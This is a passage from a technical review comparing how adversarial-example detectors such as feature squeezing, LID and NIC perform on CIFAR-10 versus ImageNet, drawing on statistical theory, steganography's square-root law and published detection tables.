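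The noise level σ matters at least as much as n. If the noise is 5 grey levels, the signal for next-label CW2 is 2.8 standard deviations on CIFAR-10 and 2.1 on ImageNet. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector would catch roughly 65% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and 41% on ImageNet. With noise of 2 grey levels it would catch nearly all attacks on both datasets, and with noise of 10 it would miss most of them on both.

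The model's most serious problem is that it assumes a known noise level common to all images, which real photographs do not have. A detector cannot subtract the true scene, so the residual includes fur, grass or film grain, and its strength varies between pictures. This variation does not average out as n grows. If σ is 5 grey levels, the noise variance is 25, and a 1% error in estimating it is 0.25. Next-label CW2 adds 1.76 to the variance on CIFAR-10, well above that error, but only 0.19 on ImageNet, which is below it. When this uncertainty dominates, the signal depends on ‖δ‖₂²/n and is nine times weaker on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, whereas the original calculation made it almost equal on the two datasets.

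The noise in neighbouring pixels is also correlated. This gives the detector fewer than n independent pieces of evidence, but may help it predict a pixel from its neighbours and so remove more of the scene. The attack computes the perturbation from the image, so the two are not independent, and the perturbation may happen to cancel some of the noise.

CW2 also departs from the model in a way that favours the detector. Bash and colleagues prove that when the signal is random and secret, ‖δ‖₂²/√n limits every possible test, not only those that measure power. CW2's pattern is not random or secret in this sense, because it follows from the classifier's gradients, which a detector with a copy of the classifier can also compute. A detector that had the exact pattern could test for it alone, and its signal would be ‖δ‖₂/σ, which for next-label CW2 is 2.3 times as strong on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.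 Real detectors have only partial information about the likely pattern.

The table gives the signal on ImageNet as a multiple of the signal on CIFAR-10 under these three assumptions, with σ the same on both datasets. The last five rows use the mean sizes reported in *Feature Squeezing*. For its FGSM and BIM attacks, the limit ε was half as large on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10.

| Perturbation | Pattern unknown, noise level known | Pattern unknown, noise level uncertain | Pattern known |
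|---|---|---|---|
| Same L2 size on both | 0.14 | 0.02 | 1.0 |
| Same change per value on both | 7.0 | 1.0 | 7.0 |
| CW2, next label | 0.76 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| CW2, least likely label | 1.18 | 0.17 | 2.9 |
| DeepFool | 1.36 | 0.19 | 3.1 |
| FGSM | 1.74 | 0.25 | 3.5 |
| BIM | 2.09 | 0.30 | 3.8 |

CW2 images can be nine times harder or twice as easy to detect on ImageNet, depending on what information the detector has. Under each assumption, though, moving to ImageNet makes fixed-budget attacks easier to detect relative to CW2. If pixel statistics were all that mattered, we'd expect a detector's results on CW2 to worsen relative to its results on FGSM and BIM as images grow.

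### The square-root law of steganography

People who hide messages in pictures face a similar problem and have studied it for longer. Their main result is that the amount of information one can hide securely is "asymptotically proportional to the square root of the space" (Ker, 2010, *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*).

Ker proves it first for a simple picture of n independent pixels, each either 0 or 1. An ordinary pixel is 1 with probability p, and a pixel that carries part of the message is 1 with probability q. If the message uses m pixels, it shifts the expected number of ones by m·|q − p|, while in clean pictures that number varies by about √(np(1 − p)). As n grows, counting the ones eventually detects the message with almost no errors if m grows faster than √n, but every possible detector eventually does little better than guessing if m grows more slowly than √n. With 150,528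 values instead of 3,072, the sender can therefore alter seven times as many values at the same risk of detection, but the altered share of the image is only one-seventh as large.

The law also holds in tests on real images. *The square root law of steganographic capacity* (Ker, Pevný and colleagues, 2008) found close agreement with it under four detection methods. *Empirical Validation of the Square Root Law of Steganography* (Vlasov, 2019), a student thesis at Oxford, found that the law still held for a newer hiding method on two collections of roughly 10,000 photographs each. Vlasov made the smaller pictures by cropping the larger ones, and warns that the middle of a photograph may differ in texture from the whole.

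In practice, the law can fail when images differ in texture. *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023) calls the formula unusable as it stands, because much less data can be hidden in a smooth picture than in a textured one of the same size. The law also assumes that the sender cannot imitate clean pictures perfectly. In *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009) note that a perfect imitator could hide an amount of data proportional to n, but they consider perfect imitation unlikely for anything as complex as a photograph.

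The number of pixels CW2 alters grows by far more than the sevenfold that the law permits. In *Feature Squeezing*, the attack changed about 790 pixels of a CIFAR-10 image and 16,200 of an ImageNet image when it aimed at the next label, a 21-fold rise. For the least likely label, the rise was 31-fold. This should make CW2 much easier to detect on ImageNet if every alteration leaves the same trace, as the law assumes, but CW2's alterations are weaker there. The sum of squared changes per altered pixel fell from 6.9 to 1.8 for the next label. The total squared change grew 5.3-fold for the next label, which is below the law's sevenfold, and 8.2-fold for the least likely label, which is above it.

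That agreement does not independently confirm the power calculation. Bash and colleagues point out that their result and the steganographic law rest on the same mathematical fact: for small changes, the statistical difference between altered and unaltered data grows with the square of the change in the underlying distribution.

The analogy also fails because CW2 has no secret key. A steganographer shares a key with the recipient that determines where the changes go, and Ker reports that the law requires this key to grow at least in proportion to the message. CW2 places its changes where they alter the label with the least distortion, and nothing in its objective makes it avoid smooth regions, where changes stand out. The law's condition for when detection becomes possible may carry over to CW2, but its guarantee that small enough changes evade every detector does not.

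### Why robust detection implies robust classification

The results so far concern perturbations of a known size made without regard to the detector. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, considers the worst case instead. He combines the detector and classifier into one system that either labels a picture or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean picture x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and either correctly labels or rejects each altered picture within ε of x.

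From any such system he builds a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2:

1. Given a possibly altered picture x′, run the system. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects x′, search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that picture.

Suppose that x′ lies within ε/2 of the clean image x. The search will find at least one image, because x itself is in range and the system accepts it. Any image the search finds is at most ε/2 from x′, and so at most ε from x. The system is robust at that distance, so any label it gives there is correct. A similar argument shows that a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

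The construction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any picture within ε/2 of another that the classifier labels differently. This detector may reject more clean pictures than the classifier would mislabel. Apart from computing time and the factor of two in distance, robust detection and robust classification are equally hard.

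Adding two distances requires a measure for which a detour is never shorter than the direct route. L2 and L∞ size qualify, but the usual measure of an adversarial patch, the number of neighbouring pixels it covers, does not. The search in the second step is also far beyond any practical computer, because for an ImageNet picture it covers a region with 150,528 dimensions, so Tramèr's construction yields no usable classifier. He argues that it is still informative because it needs no extra training data, and the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. He concedes that nobody has proved this for natural pictures.

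Tramèr used this result to test published claims by converting the reported error rates of 14 detectors into robust accuracy and comparing each with the best known classifier at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 implied classifiers better than any that existed. On ImageNet, the results in *Feature Squeezing* implied at least 67% robust accuracy at an L2 size of 0.5, where the best classifier in the comparison had 54%. Most of the 14 papers had tested only fixed attacks, not the worst case, which he considers the main reason for such implausible figures. For two systems with mathematical guarantees on CIFAR-10, where the figures are certain, the robust accuracies of the detector and the classifier were within two percentage points of each other.

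The reduction holds at every image size, so it does not create a gap between datasets, but any gap in robust classification carries over to robust detection. One detector in the comparison, by Ma and Liu, has results for both datasets. To match the results claimed for it, a classifier would have needed robust accuracy of 96% on CIFAR-10 at 2 grey levels and 68% on ImageNet at 1 grey level. The best classifiers had 85% and 55%. Robust classification was much less accurate on ImageNet even with half the L∞ limit, and robust detection probably has to be as well. Part of that difference is ordinary error on clean images, and the ImageNet classifier was also older.

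Shafahi and colleagues observed that a classifier allowed to answer "don't know" could avoid their limits by labelling only a tiny part of the cube. Tramèr's result limits how much this can help, because Tramèr counts rejecting a clean picture as an error. Where no classifier can be robust at some distance, no detector can be robust at twice that distance.

None of this applies to an oblivious attacker. A detector could catch every ordinary CW2 image and still accept a slightly different image. Such a detector would imply nothing about robust classification. High detection rates against standard attacks therefore do not contradict the theorem.

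### What the theory leaves out

Few practical detectors measure the power of pixel noise, and none of the formulas above describes how CW2 affects the classifier's internal activity, its logits or its answer after a blur. Detectors that rely on these may not follow the prediction. CW2 should be much harder to detect on ImageNet by pixel power when the noise level is uncertain. In the *Feature Squeezing* tests, however, reducing each colour value to 32 levels undid the attack more often on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and reducing it to 16 levels undid it about equally often on both. The theory also barely covers the move from 10 classes to 1,000. The exception is Shafahi and colleagues' observation that at least one of a thousand labels must occupy no more than a thousandth of the cube, which strengthens their guarantee for L∞ attacks. Only tests on both datasets can show which detectors get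 worse on ImageNet, and by how many percentage points.

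## Detectors tested by their authors on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Two detectors, feature squeezing and NIC, were tested by their designers on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The NIC team also tested LID (local intrinsic dimensionality), an earlier detector that its designers had tried only on small images. Feature squeezing and NIC caught about as many attacks on ImageNet as on CIFAR-10, while LID caught fewer. All three raised more false alarms on ImageNet, although the increase for feature squeezing is probably due to how the team happened to divide its images. The attackers in these tests did not know about the detector.

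### Feature squeezing

The detector in *Feature Squeezing* exploits the fragility of adversarial images. It gives the classifier a picture and several filtered copies of it, and raises an alarm if the answers differ too much. Filtering should barely change the answer for a clean picture, but it often undoes a small perturbation. The team used three kinds of filter:

- Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. With i bits there are 2ⁱ levels, so five bits leave 32, about 8 grey levels apart.
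- Median smoothing slides a small window over the picture and replaces each value with the median of the values in the window. This removes isolated specks but keeps edges fairly sharp.
- Non-local means takes the small patch around a pixel, searches a wider area for similar patches and averages them. Random noise tends to cancel in the average. The setting "11-3-4" means a search area of 11 × 11 pixels, patches of 3 × 3 and a filter strength of 4.

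Let g(x) be the list of probabilities that the classifier gives to its labels for picture x. The score for one filter is the L1 distance between the two lists, or the sum of the absolute differences:

s(x) = ‖g(x) − g(filtered x)‖₁.

The score runs from 0, when the classifier gives the picture and its filtered copy identical probabilities, to 2, when it moves all its probability to other labels. If it gives a picture 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and gives the filtered copy 0.2 and 0.8, the score is 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4, twice the probability that moved. The detector uses the largest score from any of its filters, because different filters undo different attacks.

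The team used 100 attacked pictures for each attack and an equal number of clean ones. They split the pictures at random into two halves, one for setting the threshold and the other for measuring the results. They set the threshold from clean pictures alone, at a level that no more than 5% of them exceeded. The best combination on each dataset used five-bit colour, a 2 × 2 median filter and non-local means, with slightly different settings for non-local means.

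The table shows detection rates for successful attacks. CW∞ and CW0 are versions of the Carlini–Wagner attack that minimise, respectively, the largest change to any pixel and the number of changed pixels. JSMA, which also changes few pixels, needed more memory on ImageNet than the team's computer had.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 20.8% | 43.4% |
| BIM | 55.0% | 64.4% |
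| DeepFool | 77.4% | 78.6% |
| CW2, next label | 100% | 91.5% |
| CW2, least likely label | 100% | 100% |
| CW∞, next label | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| CW∞, least likely label | 100% | 100% |
| CW0, next label | 98.1% | 98.2% |
| CW0, least likely label | 100% | 100% |
| JSMA, next label | 83.7% | – |
| JSMA, least likely label | 88.5% | – |
| All successful attacks | 84.5% | 85.9% |
| False positive rate | 4.9% | 8.3% |
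| AUC | 0.957 | 0.942 |

The overall detection rate is slightly higher on ImageNet, but it covers a different set of attacks on each dataset. Over the nine attacks run on both, the average detection rate is 83.3% on CIFAR-10 and 86.0% on ImageNet. FGSM and BIM account for all of that increase. Without them, the average is 96.2% on CIFAR-10 and 95.2% on ImageNet.

The detector is weakest against FGSM on both datasets, which surprised the team, since FGSM is one of the oldest and simplest attacks. They suspect that its perturbations are too large for the filters, which work best on small ones. An FGSM picture often keeps its wrong label after filtering, so the score stays low. Perturbation size may also explain the better result on ImageNet, where ε was half as large for both FGSM and BIM. ImageNet's thousand labels may help too, because the detector needs the classifier's answer to change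 but not to become correct, and more labels mean many more wrong answers it can change to.

The detector did much better on MNIST than on either of these datasets, catching 98.2% of successful attacks at a false positive rate of 4.0%. On these figures, its accuracy drops sharply from MNIST to CIFAR-10 but very little from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet.

### The rise in false positives

The false positive rate rose from 4.9% on CIFAR-10 to 8.3% on ImageNet, which is doubtful evidence that clean ImageNet photographs are harder to recognise as clean. The team set the threshold for each dataset so that 5% of the clean scores in one half of a random split exceeded it. If filtering disturbs the classifier's answers more on one dataset, the clean scores are higher, but so is the threshold, and the false positive rate on the other half should still be close to 5%.

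The measured half of the ImageNet collection held about 450 clean pictures, so a false-alarm rate of 8.3% means about 37 false alarms, where 5% would give 22 or 23. Chance affects both the threshold and the false-alarm count, with a combined standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, so the result is 2.3 standard deviations above 5%. That is unusual, but an uneven split is still the simplest explanation. The threshold was too low for the measured half, which also inflated the detection rate.

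The thresholds are better evidence of how much each filter disturbs clean pictures. They were similar on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet for five-bit colour (0.33 and 0.35) and the 2 × 2 median filter (1.13 and 1.15). Non-local means at the setting 11-3-4 disturbed clean ImageNet pictures more, with a threshold of 1.04 compared with 0.75 on CIFAR-10. Some harsher filters disturbed CIFAR-10 pictures more. A 3 × 3 median filter needed a threshold of 1.94 on CIFAR-10 but only 1.66 on ImageNet, probably because a window of that size removes more of what a 32 × 32 picture contains.

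The AUC is the fairest single measure for comparison because it needs no threshold. It fell from 0.957 to 0.942, a small drop that is subject to some sampling error.

### Four missed CW2 pictures

The largest fall in the table is for CW2 aimed at the next label, from 100% on CIFAR-10 to 91.5% on ImageNet. *Feature Squeezing* gives percentages without counts, but its rates for each separate filter against this attack are all multiples of 1/47 on both datasets. The detector therefore almost certainly caught 47 of 47 images on CIFAR-10 and 43 of 47 on ImageNet.

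The exact 95% confidence interval for 47 of 47 runs from 92.5% to 100%, and for 43 of 47 from 79.6% to 97.6%. The intervals overlap. Another way to see how little four misses prove is to ask how often they would all land in the same dataset by luck. If the detector were equally good on both, the chance that all four fell among the 47 ImageNet pictures would be

(47 × 46 × 45 × 44) / (94 × 93 × 92 × 91) ≈ 0.058,

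and the chance that they all fell on one side or the other would be twice that, or about 12%. A real drop is possible, but the test was too small to establish one. When CW2 aimed at the least likely label, the detector missed nothing on either dataset, and the rates there fit 49 pictures each.

The change from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet also varies between the separate filters. With its own threshold, five-bit colour caught 38 of 47 next-label pictures on CIFAR-10 and 45 of 47 on ImageNet. The 2 × 2 median filter fell from 46 to 42, while non-local means at 11-3-4 caught 44 on both. On ImageNet, five-bit colour alone did better than the full detector, which caught 43. The full detector takes the largest of three scores, so it needs a higher threshold to limit false alarms (1.21, compared with 0.35 for five-bit colour alone). That higher threshold caused at least two of its four misses. The team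 expects that a separate threshold for each filter would avoid this loss.

Something about ImageNet may still contribute to the misses. With a threshold of 1.21, the detector flags an image only if filtering moves more than 0.605 of the probability between labels. The ImageNet classifier gave the wrong label an average probability of only 76% in these attacks, compared with 98% for the CIFAR-10 classifier. If a picture has 0.6 on the wrong label and 0.4 on the right one, the score is only 1.2 even when filtering moves everything to the right label, so the detector misses the attack. Low confidence cannot fully explain the misses, since the attacks on the least likely label had the same average confidence and the detector caught them all. But ImageNet's list puts related labels, such as dog breeds, next to one another, so the "next" label is often closely related to the true one. A classifier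 is more likely to divide its probability between two such labels, both before and after filtering.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

The local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) detector uses the classifier's internal activations. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) starts from the idea that natural pictures occupy a thin, curved surface within the space of all possible pictures. An adversarial perturbation can push a picture off that surface in any direction, so the picture's surroundings should appear to have more dimensions than those of a clean picture.

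The number of dimensions around a point can be read from how fast neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius takes in four times the area, and in a solid it takes in eight times the volume. In general, if doubling the radius multiplies the number of neighbours by 2ᵐ, the dimension is m. Formally, if F(r) is the share of other pictures within distance r, the local intrinsic dimensionality is the limit of r·F′(r)/F(r) as r shrinks to zero. In practice the LID team estimate it from the distances r₁ ≤ r₂ ≤ … ≤ rₖ to the k nearest neighbours:

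LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) · Σ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹, with the sum over i from 1 to k.

For four neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest and averaging the logarithms gives −0.59. The estimate is the negative reciprocal of that average, 1.7. For distances of 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.080 and the estimate rises to 12.5. A high value therefore means that even the nearest neighbours are almost as far away as the k-th.

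To build a detector from this measure, the LID team proceed as follows:

1. Take a batch of 100 clean pictures. Make an adversarial copy of each one, and a noisy copy whose random noise has the same L2 size as the adversarial perturbation.
2. Run all the pictures through the classifier and record the activations, the numbers that each layer passes on.
3. At each layer, estimate the LID of every picture from its k nearest neighbours among the clean pictures in the batch. For CIFAR-10 the team used k = 20.
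4. Train a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to separate adversarial pictures from clean and noisy ones, using one LID estimate per layer.

The noisy copies stop the detector from classifying every disturbance as an attack. The CIFAR-10 network had 26 layers by the team's count, so the detector received 26 numbers for each picture. With k = 20, each estimate has a standard error of roughly 23% even if the theory holds exactly, and the team acknowledge that estimates from such small samples are unstable. They rely on the trained combination of layers to compensate.

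On CIFAR-10, the LID detector reached an AUC of 0.989 against CW2 (called "Opt" in the paper), but only 0.824 against FGSM. Unlike feature squeezing, it needs examples of an attack to train on. When trained on FGSM alone, it still reached an AUC of 0.933 against CW2. Almost all the useful signal came from the last layers of the network, and LID barely separated adversarial images from clean ones in the earlier, convolutional layers.

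LID's ImageNet results come from Ma, Liu and colleagues (2019), who tested it alongside their own detector in *NIC*. They report that LID's average detection rate fell from 90% on CIFAR-10 to 82% on ImageNet, though the nine ImageNet rates in their table average 81%. LID's false positive rate rose from 5.6% to 14.5%. In slides for the same work, they say that LID performs poorly on large images.

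Against CW2, LID's detection rate fell from 86% to 78% for the next label and from 88% to 80% for the least likely one. Both falls are close to the average across attacks, so LID was not unusually weak against CW2. The rate fell most against BIM, from 96% to 78%, and hardly changed against DeepFool, the other minimum-norm attack, at 84% and 83%. With about 100 pictures per attack, a fall of eight points could easily be chance. The fact that the rate fell for all nine attacks is stronger evidence of a real decline, though the nine results are not independent if the team attacked the same pictures each time.

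The rates on CIFAR-10 are already lower than the original AUC would suggest. If the scores of clean and adversarial images followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.989 would correspond to a detection rate of about 95% at a false positive rate of 5.6%, but the NIC team found 86% and 88%. The NIC team used a different network and took their attack settings, chosen for high confidence, from *Feature Squeezing*, whereas the LID team used default settings. Lu and colleagues, whom the NIC team cite, found that LID is sensitive to the attack's confidence parameter. Part of LID's weakness in this comparison may therefore be unrelated to ImageNet.

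### Why LID might weaken on ImageNet

The NIC team attribute the fall to ImageNet's pictures. They argue that these contain more noise and that even clean ones lie relatively far from one another, so the boundary between clean and adversarial pictures is harder to find. The argument about distance is incomplete, because the estimator uses only the ratios rᵢ/rₖ of neighbour distances, and multiplying every distance by ten leaves its result unchanged. Larger distances matter only if they also become more equal, with the nearest neighbour almost as far away as the twentieth. Noise could have that effect, because it adds a similar amount to every distance.

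Batch size is another possible explanation. A random batch of 100 images contains about 10 from each class in CIFAR-10, but an average of only 0.1 from each class in ImageNet. A given clean ImageNet image therefore has less than a 10% chance of sharing its batch with another image of the same class.

This should matter most in the last layers, where a trained classifier has grouped the pictures by class and where LID gets most of its signal on CIFAR-10. A clean CIFAR-10 picture might have 10 neighbours of its own class at distance 1 and its next 10 at distance 4, giving an estimate of 1.4. A clean ImageNet photograph with no other pictures of its class in the batch might have all 20 neighbours spread evenly between distances 3.5 and 4, giving an estimate of about 16. These distances are invented, but the point doesn't depend on their exact values. Without other pictures of its class in the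 batch, a clean picture looks isolated, which the detector treats as a sign of an attack.

Both explanations predict more false alarms on ImageNet, as the NIC team found, so the team's results don't show which is right. A larger batch could help show this. An ImageNet batch would need about 10,000 photographs to have 10 examples per class, as a CIFAR-10 batch of 100 does. If detection recovered at that size, the shortage of classmates would be the likelier cause; otherwise noise would be. The LID team found that batches of 1,000 gave a higher best AUC against CW2 on CIFAR-10 and two other small datasets, but a larger sample also makes the estimates steadier, whatever the number of classes.

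The argument from batch size has two weak points. It applies only if the NIC team kept the original batch size of 100 for ImageNet. Also, some ImageNet classes are closer to one another than others are. A batch with only one husky may still contain about a dozen dogs of other breeds, which could partly substitute for other huskies.

### NIC: checking each layer against clean pictures

NIC (neural-network invariant checking) borrows an idea from software security. An invariant is a condition that holds whenever a program runs normally, such as "this number is never negative", and checking it can reveal that an attacker has interfered. Neural networks have no exact invariants, so NIC learns from clean images what normally happens inside the network and treats large departures as signs of an attack. It needs no adversarial images for training.

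NIC learns two kinds of invariant. A value invariant describes the usual activations in a single layer, and a provenance invariant describes how activations in one layer usually lead to those in the next. NIC uses both because an attack may produce unusual activations within a layer, or may keep each layer's activations plausible but make the transition between layers unusual.

Learning the provenance invariants directly would be impractical, since one layer in the team's networks had 802,816 neurons. The team instead cut the network off after each layer, froze everything before the cut and trained a small new output stage to predict the original labels from that layer alone. The provenance invariant then describes which pairs of predictions normally occur in neighbouring layers. An early layer might predict "bat" for a bird because both have wings, and the next layer might correct this to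 "bird", but a change from "dog" to "bird" would be much more suspicious.

NIC represents each invariant with a one-class support vector machine, which is trained only on clean examples and learns a boundary around them. A final machine of the same type combines the results from all layers and determines whether to raise an alarm. On an MNIST network, machines limited to flat boundaries caught 12% of next-label CW2 pictures, while those with the flexible boundaries that NIC uses caught all of them.

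The team tested NIC on two CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks, with about 100 attacked pictures for each attack on each network. "Extra time" is the increase in processing time per picture.

| Network | Dataset | CW2, next label | CW2, least likely label | DeepFool | False positive rate | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's network | CIFAR-10 | 96% | 100% | 91% | 4.2% | 9% |
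| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | 97% | 100% | 93% | 3.8% | 8% |
| MobileNet | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7.2% | 18% |
| VGG19 | ImageNet | 93% | 100% | 89% | 9.9% | 19% |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 96% | 100% | 90% | 13.8% | 21% |
| ResNet50 | ImageNet | 96% | 100% | 92% | 14.6% | 28% |

NIC's detection rates are nearly the same on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Its lowest rate against CW2 is 93%, and it detected every CW2 image that targeted the least likely label. It also reliably detected FGSM images on both datasets, where feature squeezing failed. But its false positive rate rises from about 4% on CIFAR-10 to between 7.2% and 14.6% on ImageNet.

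The NIC team attribute the false alarms to the size and variety of ImageNet's pictures. This can explain only part of the increase, because the false-alarm rate also doubles from one ImageNet network to another. The difference between MobileNet and ResNet50 is 7.4 percentage points, more than twice the difference between DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and MobileNet on ImageNet. The classifier's accuracy doesn't explain the variation either. According to *Feature Squeezing*, top-five accuracy is 93.0% for Inception v3 and 88.3% for MobileNet, yet NIC raised nearly twice as many false alarms on Inception v3.

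The false positive rate also varies for a single network. For VGG19, the team report a rate of 15.2% in separate tests against visible alterations, such as simulated dirt on the camera lens, compared with 9.9% in the tests above.

### What each invariant contributes against CW2

The NIC team also tested each kind of invariant alone and compared the results with those of LID and feature squeezing. They tested the denoising detectors MagNet and HGD too, but one only on CIFAR-10 and the other only on ImageNet, so those results can't show a gap between the datasets. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure first, then the ImageNet figure.

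| Detector | CW2, next label | CW2, least likely label | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provenance invariants alone | 89% → 84% | 89% → 86% | 2.6% → 5.8% |
| Value invariants alone | 82% → 90% | 88% → 92% | 1.2% → 1.4% |
| NIC, both kinds | 96% → 96% | 100% → 100% | 3.8% → 7.2% |
| LID | 86% → 78% | 88% → 80% | 5.6% → 14.5% |
| Feature squeezing | 100% → 92% | 100% → 100% | 4.9% → 8.3% |

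Against CW2, the detection rates of the two kinds of invariant nearly swap between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Provenance invariants catch slightly less on ImageNet and value invariants slightly more, and together they reach the same rate on both datasets. Neither kind is enough alone, because CW2 limits only the total length of the perturbation, not which part of the network's behaviour it disturbs. If the two kinds missed next-label images independently, NIC would catch about 98% on either dataset, slightly more than the 96% it did catch.

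The pattern reverses for DeepFool, the other minimum-norm attack. Provenance invariants improved from 69% on CIFAR-10 to 81% on ImageNet, while value invariants fell from 78% to 53%. Large images therefore do not favour the same kind of invariant against all small perturbations.

On both datasets, NIC's false positive rate is the sum of the rates for its provenance and value invariants: 2.6% + 1.2% = 3.8% on CIFAR-10, and 5.8% + 1.4% = 7.2% on ImageNet. We'd expect this if NIC flags an image whenever either kind of invariant does, and the two almost never flag the same clean image. In that case, provenance invariants account for 3.2 of the 3.4 points by which the rate is higher on ImageNet, and value invariants for the other 0.2.

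That is evidence against noise as the main cause, because noise in a photograph should disturb the raw activations that value invariants describe at least as much as the label predictions that provenance invariants describe. The number of classes is a more plausible cause. A provenance invariant uses two lists of label probabilities, which together contain 20 numbers on CIFAR-10 and 2,000 on ImageNet. With 1,000 labels, 120 of them dog breeds, the predictions of neighbouring layers can differ in many more ways without an attack. This is an inference, since the networks differ as well as the datasets.

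For a user who can tolerate few false alarms, value invariants alone may be a better detector of CW2 than the complete system, since they detected 90% to 92% of CW2 images on ImageNet with 1.4% false positives. But they would be a poor general detector, because against CW0 on ImageNet they caught only 29% of images aimed at the next label and 12% of those aimed at the least likely label.

The comparison of NIC with LID pairs NIC's detection rates with false positive rates from different networks. The team say they used Carlini and Wagner's network for CIFAR-10 and Inception v3 for ImageNet, and NIC's detection rates are consistent with that. But the false positive rates listed for NIC, 3.8% on CIFAR-10 and 7.2% on ImageNet, are the ones the team report elsewhere for DenseNet and MobileNet. On Inception v3, NIC's false positive rate was 13.8%, almost the same as LID's 14.5%. NIC still caught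 more attacks, but its apparently lower false positive rate on ImageNet may come from comparing results from different networks.

The NIC team probably copied the feature squeezing row from *Feature Squeezing*, so it isn't an independent check on the earlier results either. The detection and false positive rates match the published ones to the last rounded digit for every attack, although *Feature Squeezing* used DenseNet and MobileNet.

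### Samples, attack settings and networks

All these detection rates come from small samples. With 100 attacked pictures, NIC's 96% against next-label CW2 is compatible with a true rate from 90% to 99%, and LID's 78% with one from 69% to 86%. A researcher would need about 380 attacked pictures from each dataset to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from 96% to 91% at the usual significance level. The tests could therefore reveal a collapse on ImageNet, and they rule one out for feature squeezing and NIC, but they could easily miss a drop of five percentage points.

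The false positive rates for NIC are much more precise, because the team set aside a fifth of each dataset for testing, which gives thousands of clean images. This difference in precision may affect which changes the results show. A rise in false positives from 4% to 7% is clear with thousands of images, but an equal drop in detection could not be distinguished from sampling error with only a hundred.

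How each team chose its settings also affects the figures. The feature squeezing team tried several combinations of filters on each dataset and reported the best one, which tends to overstate how well the detector would do on new pictures. The NIC team had to set up LID for ImageNet without published results to guide them. Rivals also have less reason than a method's designers to search for its best settings. The LID team acknowledges that attacks with carefully tuned parameters might be stronger than the ones it used.

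Every comparison between the datasets also changes the classifier. The feature squeezing tests used a DenseNet with 94.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and a MobileNet with 68.4% accuracy on ImageNet. The NIC team tested several networks on each dataset but used no architecture on both. Their false positive rates varied widely across the four ImageNet networks. The rate was about twice the CIFAR-10 rate with MobileNet and almost four times the CIFAR-10 rate with ResNet50.

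Ma and Liu's detector, NIC, had results that looked implausibly good in Tramèr's comparison. Those results were measured against oblivious attackers, so they do not show how well NIC resists an attacker who knows about it.

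## Comparisons of several detectors in one test setup

Designers who test their own detectors choose different classifiers, attack settings and samples, which makes their results hard to compare. Aldahdooh and colleagues removed some of these differences by running eight detectors on four datasets, with one classifier per dataset and the same attack software throughout. Seven of the eight ran on both CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet. Six caught a smaller share of attacks on Tiny-ImageNet than on CIFAR-10. The seventh, NIC, caught every attack on Tiny-ImageNet, a suspiciously good result. They did not run their own tests on full ImageNet.

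### Eight detectors on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet

Besides feature squeezing, LID and NIC, the comparison includes five detectors:

- KD+BU combines two measurements. Kernel density is how closely training pictures of the predicted class crowd around the picture in the network's activations. Bayesian uncertainty is how much the classifier's answer varies when random units inside it are off.
- DNR, from *Deep neural rejection against adversarial examples* (2020), trains support vector machines (SVMs), a standard kind of statistical classifier, on several late layers of the network. It rejects a picture if no class gets a high enough combined score.
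- SFAD, from *Revisiting Model's Uncertainty and Confidences for Adversarial Example Detection* (2021), also adds classifiers to the last few layers. It raises an alarm if they are uncertain, have low confidence or disagree with the original classifier.
- NSS (natural scene statistics) checks whether neighbouring pixels vary together as they do in ordinary photographs.
- MagNet rebuilds the picture with a network trained on clean pictures and measures how much the copy differs from the original.

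The attackers did not know about the detectors and counted any wrong label as a success. KD+BU and LID had an advantage because the testers trained a separate version of each for every attack. They trained NSS only on PGD images and the other five detectors only on clean images.

The CIFAR-10 tests use 18 white-box attacks (those that use the classifier's gradients), and the Tiny-ImageNet tests use 17. Thirteen attacks appear in both sets with the same settings. The table gives the published averages and averages recalculated over those 13. Each cell gives the CIFAR-10 figure first, then the Tiny-ImageNet figure.

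| Detector | Detection rate, all attacks | Detection rate, 13 shared attacks | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KD+BU | 46.3% → 30.6% | 56.5% → 29.4% | 3.9% → 1.9% |
| LID | 67.1% → 45.9% | 75.6% → 42.5% | 10.0% → 8.1% |
| NSS | 47.9% → 44.8% | 56.4% → 46.6% | 6.6% → 21.9% |
| Feature squeezing | 43.9% → 28.6% | 36.2% → 26.6% | 5.1% → 5.3% |
| MagNet | 10.1% → 1.2% | 6.1% → 1.3% | 0.8% → 0.9% |
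| DNR | 27.2% → – | 26.2% → – | 10.0% → – |
| SFAD | 51.7% → 35.5% | 52.5% → 39.8% | 10.9% → 16.4% |
| NIC | 78.7% → 100% | 79.7% → 100% | 10.1% → 10.1% |

With matched attacks, the fall grows from 16 to 27 points for KD+BU and from 21 to 33 points for LID, but shrinks from 15 to 10 points for feature squeezing. These averages still depend on the choice of attacks. Eight of the 13 are versions of FGSM, BIM or PGD, and feature squeezing is weak against most attacks of this kind.

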